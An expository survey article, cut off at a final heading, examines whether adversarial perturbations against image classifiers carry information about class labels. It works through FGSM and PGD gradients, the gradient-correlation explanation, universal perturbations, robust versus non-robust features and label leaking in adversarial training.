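# Do adversarial perturbations carry information about class labels? The gradient-correlation explanation and its critics

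## What would it mean for a perturbation to carry information about a label?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a classifier's output. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), pixel changes too small to see caused GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, to give a photograph of a panda a different label. Such a perturbation looks like coloured static when magnified, and much early work treated it as an accident of high-dimensional inputs or of chance patterns in the training data.

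According to *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), a prevailing hypothesis is that perturbations look like random noise but contain class-specific features. One explanation for these features is that the gradients attackers use depend on a label and are similar for images of the same class, so the perturbation contains a pattern that belongs to the class. Whether this explanation is right depends a good deal on what "carrying information about a label" means.

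### Classifiers and their gradients

An image classifier takes an image, stored as a long list of numbers $x$ (one for each colour value of each pixel), and returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_k$ for $k$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A loss function measures how badly the probabilities fit a label $y$. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label:

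$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1.

Training uses the weight gradient of this loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, which shows how to adjust each weight to lower the loss on a fixed image. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The input gradient has one entry for each entry of the image, so one can display it as a picture.

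It also depends on a label, because the loss does. Whoever computes it has to put some label into the formula: the true one, the model's own prediction, or a wrong class that the attacker wants the model to output. This is the attack label. (One can also differentiate a single logit instead of the loss. Where the difference matters, "loss gradient" and "logit gradient" keep the two apart.)

### How an attack builds a perturbation

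The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with the panda. It computes one input gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

With the true or predicted label in the place of $y$, the step raises the loss on that label. This is an untargeted attack, since any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack puts a chosen wrong class $t$ into the loss and steps the other way, so that the loss on $t$ falls:

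$$x_{adv} = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$$

The number $\epsilon$ limits how much each colour value can change. Ordinary digital images store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so if $\epsilon$ is 8 on that scale, a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The panda example used a much smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.007 on GoogLeNet's own numerical scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied FGSM to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their normally trained network misclassified about 63 to 69% of the altered images for $\epsilon$ from 2 to 32, compared with about 22% of unaltered images.

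Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes have so large an effect. If a score is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, adding $\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the image raises the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs with an average absolute weight of $m$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, each input adds only 0.0003 on average, but the score rises by about 0.92. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. An adversarial perturbation works because it is aligned with the weights, and in that respect it differs from noise.

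Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. With a step size $\alpha$, the untargeted version is

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y))\right)$$

where $\Pi$ (the projection) pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit. The attack recomputes the gradient at each new position. A targeted version again swaps in the label $t$ and a minus sign. Kurakin and colleagues, using a close relative of PGD, moved each value by 1 per step and took ten steps for an $\epsilon$ of 8. When they aimed at the class that the network thought least likely, the attack succeeded in more than 99% of cases. Some experiments limit the Euclidean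 length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, but the procedure is otherwise much the same.

PGD can produce very different perturbations for the same image and label. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from many random points around one image, the runs reached very similar losses, but the angles between the resulting perturbations were close to 90°. The label therefore cannot determine the perturbation pixel by pixel. The perturbations could still share a class pattern, because in thousands of dimensions a small shared component can identify a class while leaving the angle near 90°.

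The same work gave adversarial training its usual form. At each step, an attack searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image with its correct label. The resulting model is called robust because small perturbations fool it less often.

### Three claims

Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear model with a single set of weights $w$, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. The gradient of the model's score is $w$ for every image. If a high score means 7, an untargeted FGSM attack therefore adds $\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$ to every 3 and subtracts it from every 7. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

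Three different claims about this perturbation are open to test:

1. **The label claim.** An observer can recover the attack label from the perturbation alone. Here that is trivial, because the attack produces only two perturbations, one for each digit.
2. **The feature claim.** The perturbation contains patterns that predict classes in natural data. Here the pattern comes from weights that separate real 3s from real 7s almost perfectly.
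3. **The meaning claim.** Those patterns mean something to people, or to models trained in other ways. For people, this one fails here: Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a human observer would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s.

One can test whether perturbations carry information about labels by training a second classifier on the perturbations alone, paired with their attack labels, and checking whether it predicts the labels for perturbations of new images. Success would not show that the same patterns predict labels in natural images. For example, an attack could brighten the first pixel whenever the label is "cat" and the second whenever it is "dog". A classifier could then predict the label from the perturbation, even though natural images of cats do not have an unusually bright first pixel.

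Testing the feature claim requires evaluating a classifier on natural images. The main test, perturbation learning, comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). A new classifier is trained only on adversarial examples labelled with the attack's target class, then tested on clean, correctly labelled images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) argues that the classifier could not learn anything useful this way if the perturbations exploited only directions that are irrelevant to natural images. The test needs controls because the perturbations might also contain ordinary visible features of the target class.

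The meaning claim covers both people and other models, and evidence for one may not apply to the other. For people, it means that they can recognise something in a perturbation. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging many networks' perturbations for one image revealed a frog shape. For models, it means that the same patterns help with a different training objective, such as learning from images without labels. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that such patterns are shortcuts useful only in supervised learning. If that argument is right, it limits the feature claim to supervised learning but does not refute it.

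### Informative about a class, or evidence for it

An untargeted attack on a picture of a frog lowers the model's confidence in "frog", but the perturbation may still identify the class. If it lowers confidence by cancelling the frog's features, it has to match those features closely, much as a photographic negative matches its print.

A perturbation is *evidence for* a class, relative to some model, if adding it to an image raises the model's probability for that class. It is *informative about* a class if someone who knows how the attack works can infer the class from it. With the digits, the pattern the attack adds to a 3 is evidence for 7, and someone who knows the attack can infer from it that the original was a 3. Kurakin and colleagues observed the same effect at scale and named it label leaking. Their networks trained on FGSM examples classified images pushed away from their true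 labels more accurately than clean images.

*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) names two ways a perturbation can relate to a class. "Masking" is the negative of recognisable features already in the image, and "generation" is the appearance of new ones. In the paper's example, an attack turns a car into a plane. Perturbations from different networks show similar masking because they all cancel features of the same car, such as its shape and tyres. They differ more in what they generate because there are many ways to add a plane. A single perturbation can do both, so it can carry information about both the class it removes and the class it adds.

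The sign matters for experiments too. A classifier trained only on untargeted perturbations, each paired with the true label, would learn in the digit case to associate the pattern for 7 with the label 3. It could then classify every new perturbation correctly and still tend to label real 7s as 3s and real 3s as 7s. To avoid this problem, perturbation learning uses targeted attacks with the target as the label, so that the added pattern and the label correspond to the same class.

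### Robust and non-robust features

The feature claim needs a definition of "feature", and most of the literature takes it from Ilyas and colleagues. They consider two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a single number, rescaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. How furry an image looks could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixels that no one has a name for. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label in natural data, that is, if for some $\rho > 0$

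$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\, y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho$$

It is robustly useful if some of the correlation survives when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains the allowed perturbations, and "inf" means the lowest value that any of them can produce. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes the second quantity as the feature's correlation with the label under attack. A useful non-robust feature is clearly correlated with the label in natural data, but small perturbations can reverse that correlation.

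If a linear feature is $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and each pixel may move by $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation lowers $y \cdot f(x)$ by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. An ordinary correlation of $\rho$ therefore becomes $\rho - \epsilon \|w\|_1$ under attack. For example, two features may both have an ordinary correlation of 0.6. If the attack can shift the first by only 0.2, its correlation stays positive at 0.4, and the feature is robust. If the second spreads its weight over so many pixels that the attack can shift it by 1.5, its correlation falls to −0.9, and the feature is non-robust. Both are equally useful on clean images, so nothing in ordinary training favors the robust one.

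The idea is the same with more than two classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) associates each feature with a class and defines the feature as non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with a different class instead.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the data, on $\epsilon$ and on how one measures the size of a change, not on human perception. Ilyas and colleagues do describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but that is a separate observation that belongs with the meaning claim. They also concede that their definition admits some odd cases. For example, a useful robust feature mixed with a brittle one that predicts nothing counts as useful and non-robust. The feature claim does not depend on the distinction between robust and non-robust features. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of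 Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, ask whether perturbations contain class features and leave open which kind they are.

The claim need not hold for every perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues said they never meant to deny that some adversarial examples are "bugs", and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use features of the data.

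### The gradient-correlation explanation

An undated blog post, *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training*, states the explanation most plainly. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is the product of two factors: the difference between the predicted probabilities and the attack label, and the response of the logits to each pixel. The second factor depends on the network's weights and on which of its units are active. The weights are the same for every image, and images of one class activate similar units, so the post concludes that this factor is almost constant within a class. Images with the same label would then have similar gradients, and an attack that follows those gradients would add or subtract a similar pattern each time. The post does not measure whether the factor is almost constant. Even if it is, that supports only the label claim. The feature claim also requires that the pattern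 common to a class's gradients reflect something the network learned about how that class looks in natural data.

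## How does the label enter the input gradient, and why do inputs of one class get similar gradients?

The attack label appears in only one term of the cross-entropy loss, but changing the label can completely change the input gradient.

### The loss gradient

Take the loss $L = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$ and differentiate it with respect to a single logit $z_k$. The logarithm gives $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_k$. The term $-z_y$ gives −1 if $k$ is the attack label and 0 otherwise. Each logit depends on the input, so by the chain rule

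$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\right) \nabla_x z_k$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ equals 1 for the attack label and 0 for every other class. The logit gradient $\nabla_x z_k$ is the direction in input space that raises the score of class $k$ fastest. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of these directions. Every class other than the attack label has the positive weight $p_k$, and the attack label has the negative weight $p_y - 1$. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, write the gradient of the log-probability, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign, as the label's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients.

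The weights add up to zero, so an equivalent form is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each term leads away from the attack label and towards one rival class, and the rivals that the network thinks most likely count most. (A vector added to every logit gradient cancels out of this sum, which becomes important when people read gradients as explanations.)

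Now keep the image fixed and change only the attack label, from $a$ to $b$. The probabilities and the logit gradients stay as they were, and subtracting one loss gradient from the other leaves

$$\nabla_x L(b) - \nabla_x L(a) = \nabla_x z_a - \nabla_x z_b$$

Changing the label from $a$ to $b$ adds the difference between two class directions, $\nabla_x z_a - \nabla_x z_b$, to the loss gradient. This difference can be much larger than the original gradient. If the network gives the true class $a$ a probability of 0.99, no weight in the loss gradient for $a$ exceeds 0.01 in size. In the loss gradient for a wrong target $b$, the weights on $\nabla_x z_a$ and $\nabla_x z_b$ are about 0.99 and −1, so the gradient is nearly equal to $\nabla_x z_a - \nabla_x z_b$. FGSM and PGD keep only the signs of the gradient's entries, which removes the difference in size between the two loss gradients but not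 the difference in direction.

### Two linear examples

The simplest case is logistic regression with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a score $w \cdot x$. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x})$, and its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -y \, \sigma(-y \, w \cdot x) \, w, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The factor $\sigma(-y \, w \cdot x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. It is always positive, so the gradient is a positive multiple of $-y\,w$. All inputs with the same label therefore have gradients in the same direction, and inputs with different labels have gradients in opposite directions. That is why the attack on the handwritten 3s and 7s produced only two perturbations.

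With three classes, the gradient directions begin to vary. Consider a linear classifier with two inputs and weight vectors $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (-1, -1)$. The logits are $z_k = w_k \cdot x$, so the gradient of each logit is $w_k$. The table compares gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors.

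| Input | Attack label | Probabilities | Loss gradient | Cosine with the gradient at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | (−0.149, 0.101) | 1 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.691, 0.154, 0.154 | (−0.463, 0) | 0.83 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.117, 0.867, 0.016 | (0.101, −0.149) | −0.93 |

The two inputs of class 1 have similar gradients, although they differ in which wrong class is most likely. For (2, 0), it is class 2, so the gradient points partly towards class 2. For (1, −0.5), classes 2 and 3 are equally likely, so the vertical parts of their contributions to the gradient cancel.

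In this model, every loss gradient for label 1 is a positively weighted sum of $w_2 - w_1 = (-1, 1)$ and $w_3 - w_1 = (-2, -1)$. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.32, so the gradients of any two inputs with attack label 1 are at least that similar.

### From linear models to ReLU networks

Most image classifiers are not linear, but many are linear in pieces. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero when it is not. In a network with one hidden layer of such units, unit $i$ has incoming weights $u_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and it contributes to logit $k$ with weight $v_{ki}$:

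$$z_k = \sum_i v_{ki} \max(0, u_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \nabla_x z_k = \sum_{i \text{ active}} v_{ki} \, u_i$$

The input affects the logit gradient only through which units are active. Two images that activate the same units have identical logit gradients, and their loss gradients can differ only through the probabilities, as in the three-class example. The same holds in deeper ReLU networks, because the whole network is one linear map for a given pattern of active units.

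This makes the explanation in *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* more precise. If images of one class activate mostly the same units, their gradients share most of their terms. Suppose the terms are perpendicular and equally large, and each of two images activates 100 units. The cosine similarity of their logit gradients is then 0.8 if the images share 80 of those units, and 0.5 if they share 50.

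Gradients of different inputs are much less correlated in deeper networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) analysed ReLU networks with random initial weights. They assumed that each of two typical inputs activates half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both. The two inputs then share half of their active units, so the correlation between their gradients halves with each layer, falling to $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers, or about 0.001 after ten. By the same calculation, two images that share 90% of their active units in every layer would keep a correlation of about 0.35 after ten layers. Inputs with similar activations can therefore have quite different gradients in a deep network, but even a modest extra overlap within a class makes their gradients much more correlated than those of unrelated images.

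Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, lose much less of this correlation. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$ when such networks also use batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of each layer's values. They predicted a correlation of 0.1 for 100 layers, or 0.7 if the network also scales down each layer's contribution to a tenth. All of these results are for untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the loss of correlation but leave open by how much.

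Curvature is a further difficulty. Many newer networks use smooth activation functions, so their logit gradients change continuously from image to image and no two images share exactly the same linear map. PGD may also switch units on or off between steps, in which case the later gradients come from a different linear map than the first.

If all the weight vectors of a linear classifier are perpendicular and equally long, the gradients for one label have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, even with many classes, because each contains the same $-w_y$. Gradients for different labels are opposite when there are two classes, but with many classes they are usually close to perpendicular, because most pairs of gradients have few important classes in common.

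In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the same chain rule to argue that perturbations have a simple structure. For a network with $C$ classes, the loss gradient at any image is a combination of $C$ logit gradients, so it lies in a subspace of at most $C$ dimensions. Because the weights add up to zero, $C - 1$ dimensions are enough, so with ten classes and 3,072 inputs the gradient lies in a subspace of at most nine dimensions out of 3,072. But the argument applies to one image at a time, and another image may have completely different logit gradients. Taking the sign of each entry, as FGSM does, also generally moves the perturbation out of the subspace.

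### Does the similarity come from the label or from the images?

In the two-class linear model, every input has the same score gradient $w$, whether it is a handwritten 3, a handwritten 7 or a photograph of a bus. Inputs of one class get loss gradients in the same direction only because they have the same assigned label, not because they resemble each other.

The three-class model behaves in much the same way. The input (0, 2) belongs to class 2. With the attack label 1, its loss gradient is (−0.899, 0.851), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the gradient of (2, 0) for label 1. The two genuine members of class 1 had a similarity of only 0.83, so the label matters more here than the class of the input.

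An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues illustrates this with real networks, although they ran it for another purpose. They started from images of random noise and took a single gradient step towards a chosen class, using a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier then assigned the noise to the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks, and 24.7% for aeroplanes. The noise contained no frog, so whatever made the network classify it as one came from the label and the weights. The experiment does not show whether steps from different noise images resembled each other.

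*Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) gives a similar analysis for weight gradients in the final layer of a two-class network. The similarity of two images' weight gradients is the similarity of their internal features multiplied by a factor that is positive if the labels match and negative if they differ. The features of any two images tend to be positively aligned because the activation functions output mostly positive values. As a result, the weight gradients point in similar directions for images with the same label and in opposing directions for images with different labels, even if their features are similar.

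This ambiguity undermines the inference that if gradients agree within a class, the images of that class must share some content that the gradients reflect. It does little harm to the label claim, because an observer can use similar gradients to recover the attack label without knowing why they are similar. It also doesn't refute the feature claim, which held for the digits even though their pattern came entirely from $w$.

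The explanation also depends on the kind of attack. In an untargeted attack, the attack label is usually the true class, so images with the same label also tend to be similar. In perturbation learning, the attacker gives images of many different classes the same target. If the perturbations for that target have a common pattern, it must appear whatever the class of the image. Units that are active only for dogs cannot produce it when the images are of cars, ships and birds.

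A cleaner comparison would use the logit gradient of one fixed class, which involves no attack label. If the "dog" logit gradients of two dog images are more similar than those of a dog image and a car image, the difference must come from the images. If the gradients are equally similar for both pairs, the label accounts for the similarity.

### Directions shared across images

The strongest evidence that a deep network's gradients have something in common from image to image comes from universal perturbations, single perturbations that change the network's answer on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built them by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest extra change that did, then cut the total back to the allowed size.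 The resulting perturbations changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255, and they changed the answers of six ImageNet classifiers on 78 to 94% of new images. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

In the same paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the geometric reason. For each image, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer is perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface that separates two predicted classes. They collected these perpendicular directions for many images and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation among them. In a two-class linear model, one direction would account for all of it. In CaffeNet, an early deep network, a small number of directions accounted for much more of the variation than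 they would in a set of random vectors. A random combination of the top 100 directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of other images, compared with 10% for an equally large random perturbation drawn from the whole input space.

A smaller, more recent experiment found even greater concentration. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that removing seven directions from 784-dimensional perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their adversarial effect, while removing seven random directions had almost no effect.

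But directions shared by all images need not be tied to a particular class. A network also has more than one universal perturbation. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues generated several for the same network by changing the order of the images, pairs of them had cosine similarities of at most 0.1. There is some sign of a link to classes, since a universal perturbation sent most images to a few "dominant" labels that the attack had not targeted.

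Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed one perturbation for each class as a linear function of the network's weights, without any training images. They reached fooling rates of 34 to 51% on ImageNet networks. This is close to what we would expect from the two-class linear model, where the perturbation for a class depends only on the weights.

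Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) give more detailed evidence in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. For each class, they moved images of other classes to the boundary with that class, measured how the boundary curved there, averaged the results over many images, and kept the directions with the strongest average curvature. Adding one of the "frog" directions, a faint diamond pattern, to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the same happened with most other images. When they plotted the frog score against the amount of the pattern, the curves for different images had nearly the same shape and were only shifted up or down, so the network's response to the pattern was almost independent of the rest of the image.

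They then tested whether the network needs these directions for ordinary classification. They projected natural test images onto the most strongly curved directions, and in many cases a relatively small number of directions preserved most of the accuracy. The flattest directions contributed little. Perturbations from several attacks, including FGSM, were concentrated in the same directions that were useful for classification. They also took the main directions from a collection of perturbations instead of from the boundary, and accuracy on the projected images followed the same trend. The projection results support the feature claim more directly than a high fooling rate does, because they concern natural images with correct labels. However, the same network supplied the directions and classified the projected images, so the test shows what that network relies on but doesn't show what a new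 one could learn.

Their curves also complicate the gradient-correlation explanation. Along many of the directions, the class score was roughly symmetrical, rising whether one added or subtracted the pattern. Two images on opposite sides of the lowest point would then have gradients that point in opposite directions along the same line. Singular value decomposition cannot detect this, because it treats a vector and its negative alike. So does the average gradient outer product, which *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes as a way to find the input directions that affect a network's output most on average. Such methods can show that gradients lie along common lines, but not whether they point the same way.

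Averaging perturbations would preserve their sign, but one has to average within each class because the patterns of different classes can cancel. In a linear softmax classifier trained to its optimum, for example, the average input gradient of the loss over the training data is exactly zero, because training adjusts the biases until the average of $p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is zero for every class. Roth and colleagues found that the mean perturbation over a whole test set was tiny compared with the individual perturbations, but the class means could still be large.

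### Perturbations without their images

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, examined how a network responds to a perturbation on its own. They fed an image, a perturbation, and their sum separately to VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, and calculated how strongly the sum's 1,000 logits correlated with those of each part. As a check, they did the same with sums of two ordinary images. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network predicted the same class for the sum as for one of the two images. In 96% of those 445 pairs, that image's logits correlated more strongly with the sum's than the other image's did.

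For a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the logits of the image plus the perturbation followed those of the perturbation alone and had close to zero correlation with those of the image alone. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such a perturbation contains features of its own and that the image acts as noise. They found the reverse for PGD perturbations made for a single image, which behaved like noise when fed to the network alone. In that case, the logits of the sum correlated more strongly with those of the image.

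This counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which every perturbation contains a pattern of its class that is recognizable without the image. In a linear network, a perturbation would shift the logits by the same amount with or without its image. In VGG19 the image evidently matters, probably because a nearly blank input activates different units. Many PGD perturbations could still share a weaker pattern, which one network's response to a single perturbation might well not reveal.

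*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction that an attack follows the difference between two class directions. In a small two-layer linear network, the best perturbation for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$, where $W_e$ holds the first layer's weights and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the final-layer weights of the two classes. PGD's perturbations had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about zero for random directions.

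They also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer before the final one. They compared how much a perturbation changed each class's logit with the change predicted from the final-layer weights of the original and target classes, leaving out those two classes to avoid an automatic match. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 58.7% against 89.3%. So in more ordinary networks, knowing the original and target classes helps little in predicting how an attack affects the logits of other classes. The comparison also covers only effects on logits, not pixel patterns. Two perturbations could have the same effects and still look quite different, because each acts through the logit gradients of its own image.

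### Similarity between models

If the common pattern reflects the data, separately trained networks should learn similar ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. They generated adversarial examples with a deep network and tested two simpler models on the ones it misclassified. When a linear softmax classifier was also wrong, it assigned the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, did so in 54.3% of its errors. The agreement fits the proposal, but part of it could reflect which classes resemble each other, since any model is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

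According to *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), the part of the gradient in directions where the data do not vary depends mainly on a network's random starting weights. The paper proves that two-layer networks with different starting weights have nearly uncorrelated gradients at the same input.

How much this matters in practice depends on where real gradients lie. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, Li, Cheng and colleagues examined four normally trained ImageNet networks. Only about 1 to 2% of the gradient's squared length lay in the 400 directions that account for 90% of the variation among images. So most of the gradient has little to do with the large-scale differences between images. Li and colleagues argue that small-scale details such as texture can correlate strongly with labels, so the gradient may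 still be informative. Because these details vary slightly among images, the theorem about directions without any variation does not cover them.

### How similar are the gradients?

Direct comparisons of input gradients within and between classes are harder to find than evidence of shared directions. The closest recent figures are for weight gradients. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) compared the weight gradients of every pair of training images within each class. The average cosine similarity was typically between 0.1 and 0.2 for a network trained on clean data, and commonly between 0.3 and 0.7 for networks trained on images altered to prevent useful learning.

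Weight gradients are only a rough guide to input gradients. In the first layer of a fully connected network, let $W$ be the weights, $x$ the input image, and $e$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's pre-activation values. The weight gradient is $e\,x^\top$ and the input gradient is $W^\top e$. The cosine similarity between two images' weight gradients in this layer is therefore the cosine similarity between their $e$ vectors times the cosine similarity between the images. The similarity between their input gradients does not include the second factor, and $W$ may make the input gradients more or less alike than the $e$ vectors.

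Even so, similarities of this size would mean that the gradients of a class share a direction, although any two of them look almost unrelated. Suppose that the input gradients of a class, scaled to equal length, had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.15. Two of them would typically be about 81° apart, which is close to perpendicular. Yet each would have, on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.39 ($\sqrt{0.15}$) with the average gradient of the class, and about 15% of its squared length would lie along that average gradient. A random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions would have only about 0.03% of its squared length along it on average.

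## Can a network read the label from the perturbation?

If the gradients for a class share even a weak common direction, a network could use it to recover the attack label. The first clear sign that networks recover the label came from an attempt to defend ImageNet classifiers with adversarial training.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image-recognition network, on batches in which FGSM examples made with the true label replaced half of the images. The attack then made validation images easier for the trained network to classify. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM versions of the same images, again made with the true label, at an $\epsilon$ of 8.

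As a control, they trained and tested another network on examples perturbed by a single step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. This attack does not use the true label, and it lowered accuracy, as adversarial attacks usually do.

| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
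| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues attributed the effect to the simplicity of the attack. A single step with the true label changes the image in a predictable way, and a network that sees many such changes in training can learn to recognise them. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the example made with the true label but misclassifies one made from the same image without that label. By this measure, 79 out of 10,000 labels had also leaked in Goodfellow and colleagues' handwritten-digit network at an $\epsilon$ of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than that.

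The effect also appears on smaller images. The blog post *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* describes a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples. The network classified 92.12% of clean validation images correctly and 94.81% of adversarial ones.

In another comparison, Kurakin and colleagues changed only the label that FGSM used during training, and tested every network with true-label FGSM. At an $\epsilon$ of 8, the network trained with true-label FGSM reached 85.3% accuracy. The network trained with FGSM based on its own predicted labels reached 40.9%, little better than the 37.9% of a network without adversarial training. The two training attacks give the same perturbation when the prediction is correct, so they differ only on misclassified images. On those images, a perturbation that reveals the predicted label points to the wrong class, and a network that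 relied on it would repeat its mistakes. This would explain why the second network did not learn to read labels, but not why its training gave so little protection.

The effect vanished when Kurakin and colleagues used iterative attacks. They suggested that this was because many small steps produce more varied and less predictable perturbations than one large step. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They measured how similar the perturbations within a class are during adversarial training. Perturbations from one-step FGSM were less similar than those from iterative PGD, yet the network's predictions on the FGSM examples were more uniform. The perturbations came from differently trained networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number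 of steps.

The blog post suggests another reason. In its CIFAR-10 network, the loss rose to a peak as $\epsilon$ grew, then fell, and at an $\epsilon$ of 6 it was lower than on the clean image. A single large step overshoots the peak, while an iterative attack can stop near it. On this view, iterative attacks work because they find inputs on which the network still fails, whether or not their perturbations reveal the label.

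### Can a perturbation add information about the label?

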